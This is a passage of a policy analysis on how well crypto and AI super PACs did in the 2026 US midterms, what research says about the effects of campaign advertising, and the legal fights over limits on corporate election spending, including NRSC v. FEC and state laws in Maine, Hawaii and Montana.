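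White calls this a "back the winners" strategy. She found the same pattern in 2024, when forecasters gave 32 of the 39 candidates endorsed by Stand With Crypto at least a 75 percent chance of winning, including 27 with at least a 90 percent chance. Those odds implied at least 28 wins, even if the group did nothing beyond endorsing the candidates. Fairshake claimed a 91 percent win rate that year and said it proved voters had sent a clear message. But a win rate means little unless it is higher than the candidates' odds would have predicted.

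### Crypto's primaries and general elections

The crypto industry did much better in primaries than in November. Nearly two thirds of the money that crypto super PACs spent on competitive primaries and runoffs backed the winner, compared with 16 percent in competitive general elections. Fairshake won one of its four competitive general elections and, if White's 18 competitive races include those four, nine of its 14 competitive primaries.

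Some of the primary wins put the industries' allies in seats they may hold for years. Crypto super PACs spent nearly $8 million to help Andy Barr win the Republican Senate nomination in Kentucky, according to Grigera Naón. Barr went on to win the seat Mitch McConnell is giving up. The PACs also backed Barry Moore, a Republican Senate candidate in Alabama, and three Democrats who won House primaries in Texas, Maryland and Georgia.

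The industry also spent heavily on races it lost. It spent $10.3 million opposing Juliana Stratton, a Democrat running for the Senate in Illinois, $2.5 million opposing La Shawn Ford in a House primary in the same state, and $2.1 million opposing Oliver Gilbert in Florida. All three won their primaries and the November election. *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries* (Matt Brown, Associated Press, 2026) found that the two industries failed to get the result they wanted in most of the Illinois races they spent on in March.

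After those losses, White wrote that she couldn't tell whether voters were rebelling against tech money or the industry had simply opposed strong candidates. She thinks the November results point more clearly to a rebellion, but this overstates the evidence. Crypto's big losses in November came when Republicans it supported ran in a strong year for Democrats, so those losses do little to explain why Democratic primary voters in Illinois chose Stratton eight months earlier.

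Fairshake's one competitive win in November was in Nebraska. It spent $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent and former union leader who came unexpectedly close to unseating Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican on the Banking Committee. Osborn had also spoken well of crypto, so Fairshake was protecting Ricketts as a proven ally rather than opposing a critic. Its three losses were in Ohio, Wisconsin and Michigan. The Wisconsin candidate, Bryan Steil, chaired the House subcommittee that handles digital assets, and his defeat may hurt the industry more than the $1.9 million Fairshake spent on his race suggests.

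### The AI groups' records

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, had an even better record than Fairshake in the primaries. By the end of June, 26 of the candidates it supported had finished their primaries and 25 of them had won. Alex Bores, its main target, had lost. The group did poorly in November. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, lists three competitive general elections that it entered, all as losses: the South Carolina Senate race, Montana's 1st District and North Carolina's 1st District.

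That list depends on debatable choices. In North Carolina, Leading the Future's recorded spending helped Laurie Buckhout win her primary, so White's method would count it as a success. Jay Feely of Arizona, another Republican the group supported in the summer, also lost in November but isn't among the three. Gage also mentions a win for Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat whose seat she doesn't class as safe. The group won either one of its competitive November races or none, depending on how one treats these cases.

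The favorites backed by Leading the Future did well, as Fairshake's did, and its other wins came in safe seats. Among its candidates who lost in November, it spent the most on Darline Graham in South Carolina. It also spent $590,428 to support Aaron Flint in Montana, according to Stan.

Public First, the Anthropic-backed network that favors stronger AI rules, had a lower win rate. Bloomberg reported that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won, or 59 percent, after it spent more than $63 million. That total must include more than direct spending on federal candidates, which Gage, using Transformer's database, puts at $44.4 million for all the super PACs that want stronger AI rules, including several outside the network. The rest of Public First's money probably paid for things like issue advertising by its nonprofit.

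Public First did better with Democrats than with Republicans. Gage names four winning Democrats it supported, in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California, and four losing Republicans, two in Texas and one each in Alabama and Florida. Ricketts was its one notable Republican winner. In Florida's 25th District, the two AI networks backed opposing candidates, with Public First supporting Scott Singer against Moskowitz.

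Only some of the races Public First spent money on can be classed as safe or competitive. Its winning candidate in California, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, ran in San Francisco, where a Democrat was almost certain to win. The network also spent money on three of the competitive races that White listed after election night. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, who lost. It helped Ricketts in his primary, and he won in November. It spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win an Alabama primary, but he lost in November even though the state had redrawn the district to favor Republicans. The network got the result it wanted in two of these three, which is better than Fairshake's record in close November races, but three races are too few to prove much. The candidate it spent the most on, Bores in New York, had lost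 in June.

Two smaller groups that campaign against AI industry influence, the Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, saw all 11 of their general-election targets lose. That total counts Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten politicians were Republicans, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the groups' money from that of the Democratic wave. Their record is as weak a guide to influence as Fairshake's 74 wins out of 74, since both sets of results would probably have been much the same without the money.

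### Why wins and losses don't measure the money's effect

A super PAC's record depends partly on which races it chooses. Its spending looks effective when it backs safe incumbents and useless when it tries to rescue struggling allies, because a candidate who needs $40 million of help is often already losing. Graham may have received so much AI money because her campaign was weak. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) similarly describes the spending on her as a sign of an industry desperate to keep its allies.

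Outside groups reported spending $3.69 billion on House and Senate races, including $1.91 billion on the Republican side and $1.71 billion on the Democratic side, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*. Crypto and AI super PACs supplied about 7 percent of the total. If each side's advertising moves voters and the effects roughly cancel, a group's candidate can lose but would have lost by more without the group's spending.

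The political climate also makes win-loss records misleading. Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, notes that the country was a little over four points more Democratic than public information had suggested. In a typical race that looked tied in October, the Republican was therefore about four points behind. Fairshake was on the Republican side in all four of its competitive general elections. It had unknowingly backed underdogs, so winning one of the four is roughly what one would expect.

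Fairshake and the groups that favor light AI regulation spent more supporting Republicans than Democrats, and would have had a much better record in a Republican year. Fairshake spent about $75 million supporting Republicans and $30 million supporting Democrats, and another $36 million opposing Democrats, some of it in primaries. The AI groups had spent $18.5 million supporting Republicans and $11 million supporting Democrats by late October, according to Rouhandeh.

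It is also unclear how much voters were reacting to the industries themselves. In one poll, 56 percent said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more people named other issues, such as corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. People who called several issues "major" may have based their vote on only one of them.

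### What research finds about campaign advertising

To measure the effect of campaign spending, researchers need to estimate how the same race would have ended without it. In *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, Steven Levitt (1994) studied House elections from 1972 to 1990 in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. Their personal qualities stayed largely the same between contests, so changes in their spending could help explain changes in the vote. He found that an extra $100,000, perhaps $250,000 in today's money, changed the result by at most about a third of a percentage point. The weakness of this design is that candidates may raise more money in years when they are already doing better.

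*Political Advertising and Election Results* (Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti, 2018) compared neighboring counties in different television markets during the 2004, 2008 and 2012 presidential elections. Such counties are often alike, but their residents see different numbers of presidential advertisements. A large advertising advantage (one standard deviation) widened a party's lead by about half a percentage point, mainly by changing which party's supporters turned out, while total turnout stayed about the same.

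Presidential candidates are unusually well known, so these effects may understate what advertising can do in a Senate or House race. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) found much larger effects further down the ballot in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, which covers races from 2000 to 2018. They attribute the effects mostly to persuasion.

Experiments can rule out the possibility that stronger candidates simply attract more advertising. In 2006, Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas let Alan Gerber and three colleagues randomize the timing and volume of about $2 million of advertisements across media markets. Their study, *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), tracked the results with daily polls. The heaviest week of television raised Perry's support by roughly five points, but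 most of the gain had disappeared a week or so later. A burst of spending in September may therefore have little effect in November, which is a reason to keep advertising until election day.

Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) ran 59 survey experiments, most of them during the 2016 presidential campaign, with about 34,000 people. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* reports that seeing one advertisement moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, the latter too little to distinguish from chance. Outside the experiments, viewers may see the same advertisement dozens of times, but they also see the other side's advertisements.

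The most pessimistic finding comes from *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, and their best estimate of campaigning's average effect on whom people vote for in a general election was zero. Most of the experiments tested canvassing, phone calls and mail, so the result is weaker evidence about television advertising, which takes much of the money super PACs spend. They also found meaningful effects in primaries and in votes on ballot measures.

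In November, most voters can choose by party even if they know nothing else about the candidates. Primary candidates all have the same party label, so voters need another reason to choose one, and many know little about anyone on the ballot. A few weeks of advertising can introduce a candidate and give people a reason to vote for or against them. Primaries also have fewer voters, and the same amount of advertising faces less competition because fewer groups advertise.

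Crypto's results fit this research. The side the industry backed won 11 of 17 competitive primaries and one of eight competitive general elections. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Democratic wave hurt the industry's candidates only in the general elections and would have produced a gap even if advertising worked equally well in both rounds.

### Does fear of attack move legislators?

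Defenders of the super PACs' strategy and many of its critics think election results are the wrong way to measure its effect. If a member of Congress drops an objection to a crypto bill to avoid becoming the next target, the industry gets what it wants without spending anything on that member's race, and campaign finance filings won't show the influence.

*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan 2013) models this idea formally. In the model, an interest group can threaten to fund a politician's opponent unless the politician cooperates. If the threat works, the group never has to carry it out, so outsiders see only a small part of the money that influences politicians. The model predicts that groups with narrow aims will give mostly to candidates who are going to win easily, because those candidates have the most valuable votes to offer. Chamon and Kaplan found this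 pattern in House elections from 1984 to 1990. Fairshake's spending follows the same pattern, though so would the spending of a group that only wanted to pad its win rate.

It is hard to prove that legislators acted out of fear, because those who were persuaded would vote the same way. The number of members with an A grade from Stand With Crypto more than tripled after 2024, but many of them are Republicans who could have been following President Trump. Politicians who changed position while they were at risk are better evidence. Sherrod Brown softened his language on crypto early in his 2026 campaign, after the industry had spent $40 million to defeat him in 2024. That change is consistent with fear, but Fairshake attacked him anyway. This weakens the threat, because politicians gain nothing by giving in if they will be attacked regardless.

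The Clarity Act vote in September 2026 was a harder test of the industry's influence. Fairshake had entered the final months of the campaign with well over $100 million, but all the Senate Democrats still voted to block the industry's most important bill. Fear of Fairshake's spending did not overcome their objections to Trump's crypto businesses. It may have made them more willing to negotiate before the vote rather than reject the bill outright, but the public record is not enough to tell whether it did.

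Threats over AI carry an added risk of backlash, as the New York primary showed. Bores said the millions spent in his primary "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny. In Utah, Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia kept pushing for AI safety rules after the White House pressed him to drop a bill, and he won his state senate race in June, Axios reported. The pressure on Fiefia came from the president's staff rather than a super PAC, but other state lawmakers could still conclude from his win that they can resist pressure over AI and win elections.

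White argues that much of Fairshake's leverage came from lawmakers' fear of its dominance, and that the midterms greatly reduced it. Jaret Seiberg, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, told clients that the results were "souring the political environment for crypto." Fairshake and Leading the Future are still making threats. Fairshake's spokesman, Geoff Vetter, said members of Congress would have to choose whether to "protect consumers and American jobs or fight progress," and Leading the Future said 2028 would "show who actually cares." Crypto super PACs and Leading the Future have money left to back up these threats.

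White is probably right about senators who expect a close general election, where Fairshake's largest campaign failed and where research finds that advertising has the least effect. House members in safe seats have more to worry about, because their main danger is a primary, and crypto's side won most of the competitive primaries it entered. If retiring members oppose the industries more often in the next votes on crypto and AI bills than similar colleagues who face a primary in 2028, fear would be a likely reason.

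## The case for and against limiting corporate election spending

Public Citizen released its June count on 30 June 2026, the day the Supreme Court struck down another campaign finance limit. Claypool called corporate spending "a disaster for democracy" and warned that it would "drown out the voices of real voters", according to Common Dreams' *'A Disaster for Democracy'* (2026). Tom Garrett of the Institute for Free Speech, a legal group that opposes limits on political spending, argues that the First Amendment protects such spending as political speech.

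### Does industry money crowd out voters?

Campaign Legal Center argues that when an industry's largest companies spend heavily to elect the people who will regulate them, the companies tend to get the policies they want, and the public's concerns "take a back seat". Critics such as Claypool add that the threat of hostile advertising gives a few firms something like a veto over the rules that govern them.

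Polls and ballot results give the critics' argument mixed support. The 70 percent of Americans who told Gallup they opposed a data center in their area disagree with the AI industry's donors. But voters then rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, so the industry's money didn't override public opinion where voters could decide directly. Few people follow crypto law or the tax rate on sportsbooks, and even AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in the Blue Rose survey. A legislator loses few votes by siding with an industry on an obscure rule, so the critics' case is stronger on such rules than on issues that already anger voters.

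Weissman says that advertisements from corporate-funded super PACs discuss border security, infrastructure or fraud rather than their donors' issues. That is mostly right. Sportsbooks paid for television spots about deportation and drunk driving, and Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores over immigration enforcement. But Leading the Future also ran an advertisement against Bores that criticized state AI laws directly. Most of the advertisements were about subjects voters care about, so they hardly crowded those subjects out. The better complaint is that someone could watch dozens of them without learning what the sponsor wanted from Congress.

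None of the three industries could dictate policy in 2026. The Senate blocked the Clarity Act despite Fairshake's money, and Congress refused to override state AI laws. Sportsbooks did keep a tax increase out of Pennsylvania's 2025 budget, but by lobbying, before they had put much money into Win for America. Limits on election spending would not have restricted that lobbying.

### Spending as speech

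Television time, mail and canvassers cost money, so a limit on a group's spending also limits how many people it can reach. The Supreme Court accepts this reasoning and has held that "spending money on one's own speech must be permitted", according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). On this view, a company that a new law could ruin has as good a reason to speak as anyone, and voters are free to ignore what it says. Even Weissman accepts that the Biden administration's reading of the law threatened the crypto industry's survival.

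A ban on corporate spending would affect many groups besides Coinbase and DraftKings, because most advocacy organizations are corporations too. In its lawsuit against a new Hawaii law, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the state is silencing nonprofits and trade associations along with businesses (*U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights*, 2026). A broad ban could also stop Public Citizen, a nonprofit, from paying for a campaign to limit corporate money. Legislators could exempt nonprofits that take no company money, but then someone would have to check where each group's money came from.

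Supporters of the new donors also say that young industries are gaining a voice that older ones already had. Campaign Legal Center's own history partly supports this, since it describes oil and drug companies spending lavishly on elections and lobbying for decades. But the newcomers have far surpassed older industries in disclosed gifts to super PACs. Ripple alone had given $49.6 million by the end of March, more than twice what Koch gave. Giving the crypto industry more influence also doesn't help people who have no industry to represent them, which is the critics' main complaint.

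The November results also gave defenders of corporate spending a practical argument. About half of Fairshake's money went to the losing side, and candidates such as Sherrod Brown won while campaigning against their opponents' donors. If voters can resist the spending's influence, there is less reason to restrict it. Critics reply that companies want votes in Congress, and can get them by influencing primaries or making lawmakers fear their spending, even when their candidates lose in November. Weissman also worries about companies that have barely begun spending on elections. A trillion-dollar corporation that spent 0.03 percent of its value, or $300 million, would spend nearly twice as much as Fairshake's network spent on candidates in 2026. This warning concerns later elections, and the losses of 2026 might deter other companies.

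At least 100 members of the next Congress, a record number, will refuse corporate PAC money, according to TriplePundit's *Montana, Michigan and More U.S. States Vote to Kick Big Money Out* (2026). But that commitment covers only the older, employee-funded PACs, so a candidate can keep the commitment and still benefit from a super PAC's advertisements.

### The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling

In *NRSC v. FEC*, the Supreme Court ended the federal limits on how much a political party may spend in coordination with its candidates, for example on an advertisement that a candidate's staff helped plan. Until then, a national party could spend only $65,300 this way on most House nominees. Two Republican party committees and two politicians, including JD Vance, had sued in 2022. An appeals court ruled against them because the Supreme Court had upheld the limits in 2001. The justices overruled the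 2001 decision 6–3, along ideological lines (Martin and Totenberg, 2026, *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending*, NPR).

The 2001 decision had allowed Congress to guard against a donor's "undue influence" on officeholders. The new majority, in an opinion by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, said limits could be justified only to prevent quid pro quo corruption (a contribution in exchange for an official act) or the appearance of it. Supporters of the limits also feared that donors would use parties to evade the limits on contributions to candidates. A donor who had given a candidate the maximum of $3,500 per election could give the party up to $44,300 a year, which the party could spend on that candidate. The majority answered that the law already treats a gift earmarked for a candidate as a gift to that candidate, and that disclosure rules help catch other schemes.

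The Court's ruling gave companies no new rights in federal elections. The lawyers Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *NRSC v. FEC* that national parties still can't accept corporate money and super PACs still can't coordinate their spending with candidates. The limits on gifts to parties also remain, although NPR's report described the Court as lifting limits on what parties may raise. Executives may find parties more attractive because a party can now spend their money in coordination with a candidate. But the $25 million that the Brockmans gave Leading the Future is more than 500 times what one person may give a national party's general account in a year.

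Companies could gain more at the state level. Some states have limits like the one the Court struck down, and Hong and colleagues say whether those limits survive matters most in states where companies may give to parties but not to candidates. If the limits fall there, a sportsbook could pay through a party for advertising that a state legislator helped plan.

The ruling also makes new restrictions harder to defend in court. Critics mainly argue that corporate spending drowns out voters, but courts don't accept that as a reason to uphold a cap because it isn't quid pro quo corruption.

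### Which spending would the federal proposals have reached?

The table covers the main federal and state proposals as of early December 2026.

| Proposal | Money it targets | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DISCLOSE Act | Hidden gifts to groups that spend on elections | Congress has not passed it |
| Abolish Super PACs Act | Gifts to super PACs | Congress has not passed it |
| Constitutional amendment | Depends on the wording | 22 states have passed resolutions in favor |
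| Maine's cap | Large gifts to PACs for state and local races | Blocked; appeal argued in July |
| Hawaii's Act 11 | Corporate spending on elections in the state | Due to start 1 July 2027; two lawsuits |
| Montana's Initiative 194 | Corporate spending on elections in the state, including federal ones | Due to start 1 January 2027; challenged in court |

The DISCLOSE Act targets money from undisclosed donors, such as the roughly $60 million that Public First Action had raised from donors other than Anthropic by June, and the $21 million that a dark money group passed to MAGA Inc. It would not have reduced Public Citizen's $737 million total, because super PACs already name those donors. The bill faces the weakest legal objections of the federal proposals because *Citizens United* upheld disclosure rules and the June majority relied on them as an alternative to spending limits. Finding the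 votes would be harder. Even after their gains in November, Democrats would probably need Republican help to reach 60 in the Senate, and President Trump could veto the bill.

The Abolish Super PACs Act targets the gifts that make up nearly all of the $737 million, along with personal gifts like the Brockmans'. Its main legal obstacle is *SpeechNow*, the appeals court decision that let super PACs take unlimited sums. The Supreme Court has never reviewed that decision (Bangor Daily News, 2025), but other courts have followed it. If the act took effect, companies could still buy advertisements themselves, as *Citizens United* allows. Some might decide not to, because an advertisement with Coinbase's name on it would be harder to present as a message about American jobs.

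A constitutional amendment could overcome both decisions, and no court could strike it down for violating the First Amendment. But it needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber of Congress and then ratification by 38 states. The 22 state resolutions that Weissman cites only ask for an amendment, so they don't count toward the 38. An amendment that covered only corporations would not affect billionaires' personal gifts, and one that let Congress set limits would change nothing until Congress set them.

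Weissman also wants public financing, which would give candidates a basic sum to campaign with. It doesn't restrict anyone's speech, so it is easier to defend in court, but he admits that it couldn't fully offset outside money. Campaign Legal Center wants stricter enforcement of the rule that super PACs stay independent of candidates. That could limit how closely they coordinate on work such as canvassing, but not how much a company may give.

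### State laws in court

Nearly 75 percent of Maine voters approved a cap on donations to super PACs in November 2024, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Dinner Table Action et al. v. Schneider et al*. Under the law, no person or company could give a PAC more than $5,000 a year for independent expenditures on state and local candidates, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine. Campaign Legal Center, which is helping to defend the law, argues that super PACs give wealthy interests a way to corrupt politicians. This argument fits the only kind of corruption the Supreme Court still recognizes, the exchange of an official act for money, because a politician can make that exchange for a donation to a friendly super PAC as well as for a donation to a campaign.

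The district court permanently blocked the cap on 15 July 2025, holding that *Citizens United* ruled it out, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Dinner Table Action v. Schneider*. A federal appeals court in Boston heard arguments on 29 July 2026, as Miller (2026) reported in *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*, and has apparently not ruled yet. The law professor Lawrence Lessig, who supports the cap, thinks courts have repeated *SpeechNow*'s reasoning without examining it. *If not now, when?* (Lessig, 2026), his account of the hearing, begins with *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that upheld racial segregation, and the many courts that went on repeating it. If the Boston court upholds the cap, it will contradict the court that decided *SpeechNow*, and the Supreme Court would have a strong reason to take the case.

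A cap like Maine's is best suited to the kind of spending sportsbooks did in state races. It would not have applied to the $2 million campaign against Senator Susan Collins, because she holds federal office.

Hawaii and Montana took a different approach. Corporations get their existence and their powers, such as the power to own property, from state law, and the two states' laws leave election spending out of those powers. Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, whose paper helped to inspire Montana's measure, says in The Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026) that no court has ever required a state to grant the power to spend in politics. In the Hawaii State Legislature's *SB2471 CD2* (2026), legislators also compared companies with charities. Federal courts let Congress bar charities from campaigning because charities get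 tax benefits, and companies get benefits from the state too, including limited liability.

Opponents see this approach as a ban on speech. Reason's *Hawaii's end run around ‘Citizens United’ faces a First Amendment roadblock* (2026) argues that Hawaii has relabeled speech as a "power" so that the state can take it away. *Citizens United* rejected the idea that a state may require corporations to give up speech in return for advantages such as limited liability, which is a serious problem for the legislators' comparison. Montana has already lost a similar case, in 2012, when the Supreme Court struck down its century-old ban on corporate election spending. Moore's argument about corporate powers is new, but the justices who decided *NRSC* are unlikely to welcome a law designed to get around *Citizens United*.

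Hawaii's Act 11, which the governor signed in May 2026, also applies to companies from other states that do business in Hawaii, but it exempts news organizations. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Grassroot Institute, a local think tank that Garrett's organization represents, have both sued. Judge Leslie Kobayashi, who has both cases, had not ruled on either request to block the law by mid-November, according to Wing's *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (2026). More than a dozen other states have considered similar bills, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hawaii’s New Law on Corporate Donations Is a Model for US States*.

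Montana voters approved Initiative 194 by 65 percent to 34 on 3 November. That vote is better evidence of public opinion on corporate election money than a poll on data centers. The state Republican Party and several nonprofits sued to overturn it that night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result. The party isn't a corporation, but it often benefits from corporate spending, according to Winger (2026) in *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative*.

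Both laws may also lack committed defenders. Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, has refused to defend the initiative (Ambarian, 2026, *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court*), and the group that sponsored it has asked to defend it in his place (O’Brien, 2026, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*). Hawaii's attorney general leaves office on 7 December, and Fukumoto (2026), in *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, urges state senators to ask the nominee, Matthew Dvonch, where he stands on defending the law.

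Montana's law covers federal races, so it appears to be aimed at spending such as the $590,428 that Leading the Future spent on Aaron Flint's House campaign there. But Andreessen Horowitz gave its $50 million to a national super PAC that could use the money in any state. A court would have to decide whether such a gift counts as spending on a Montana election.
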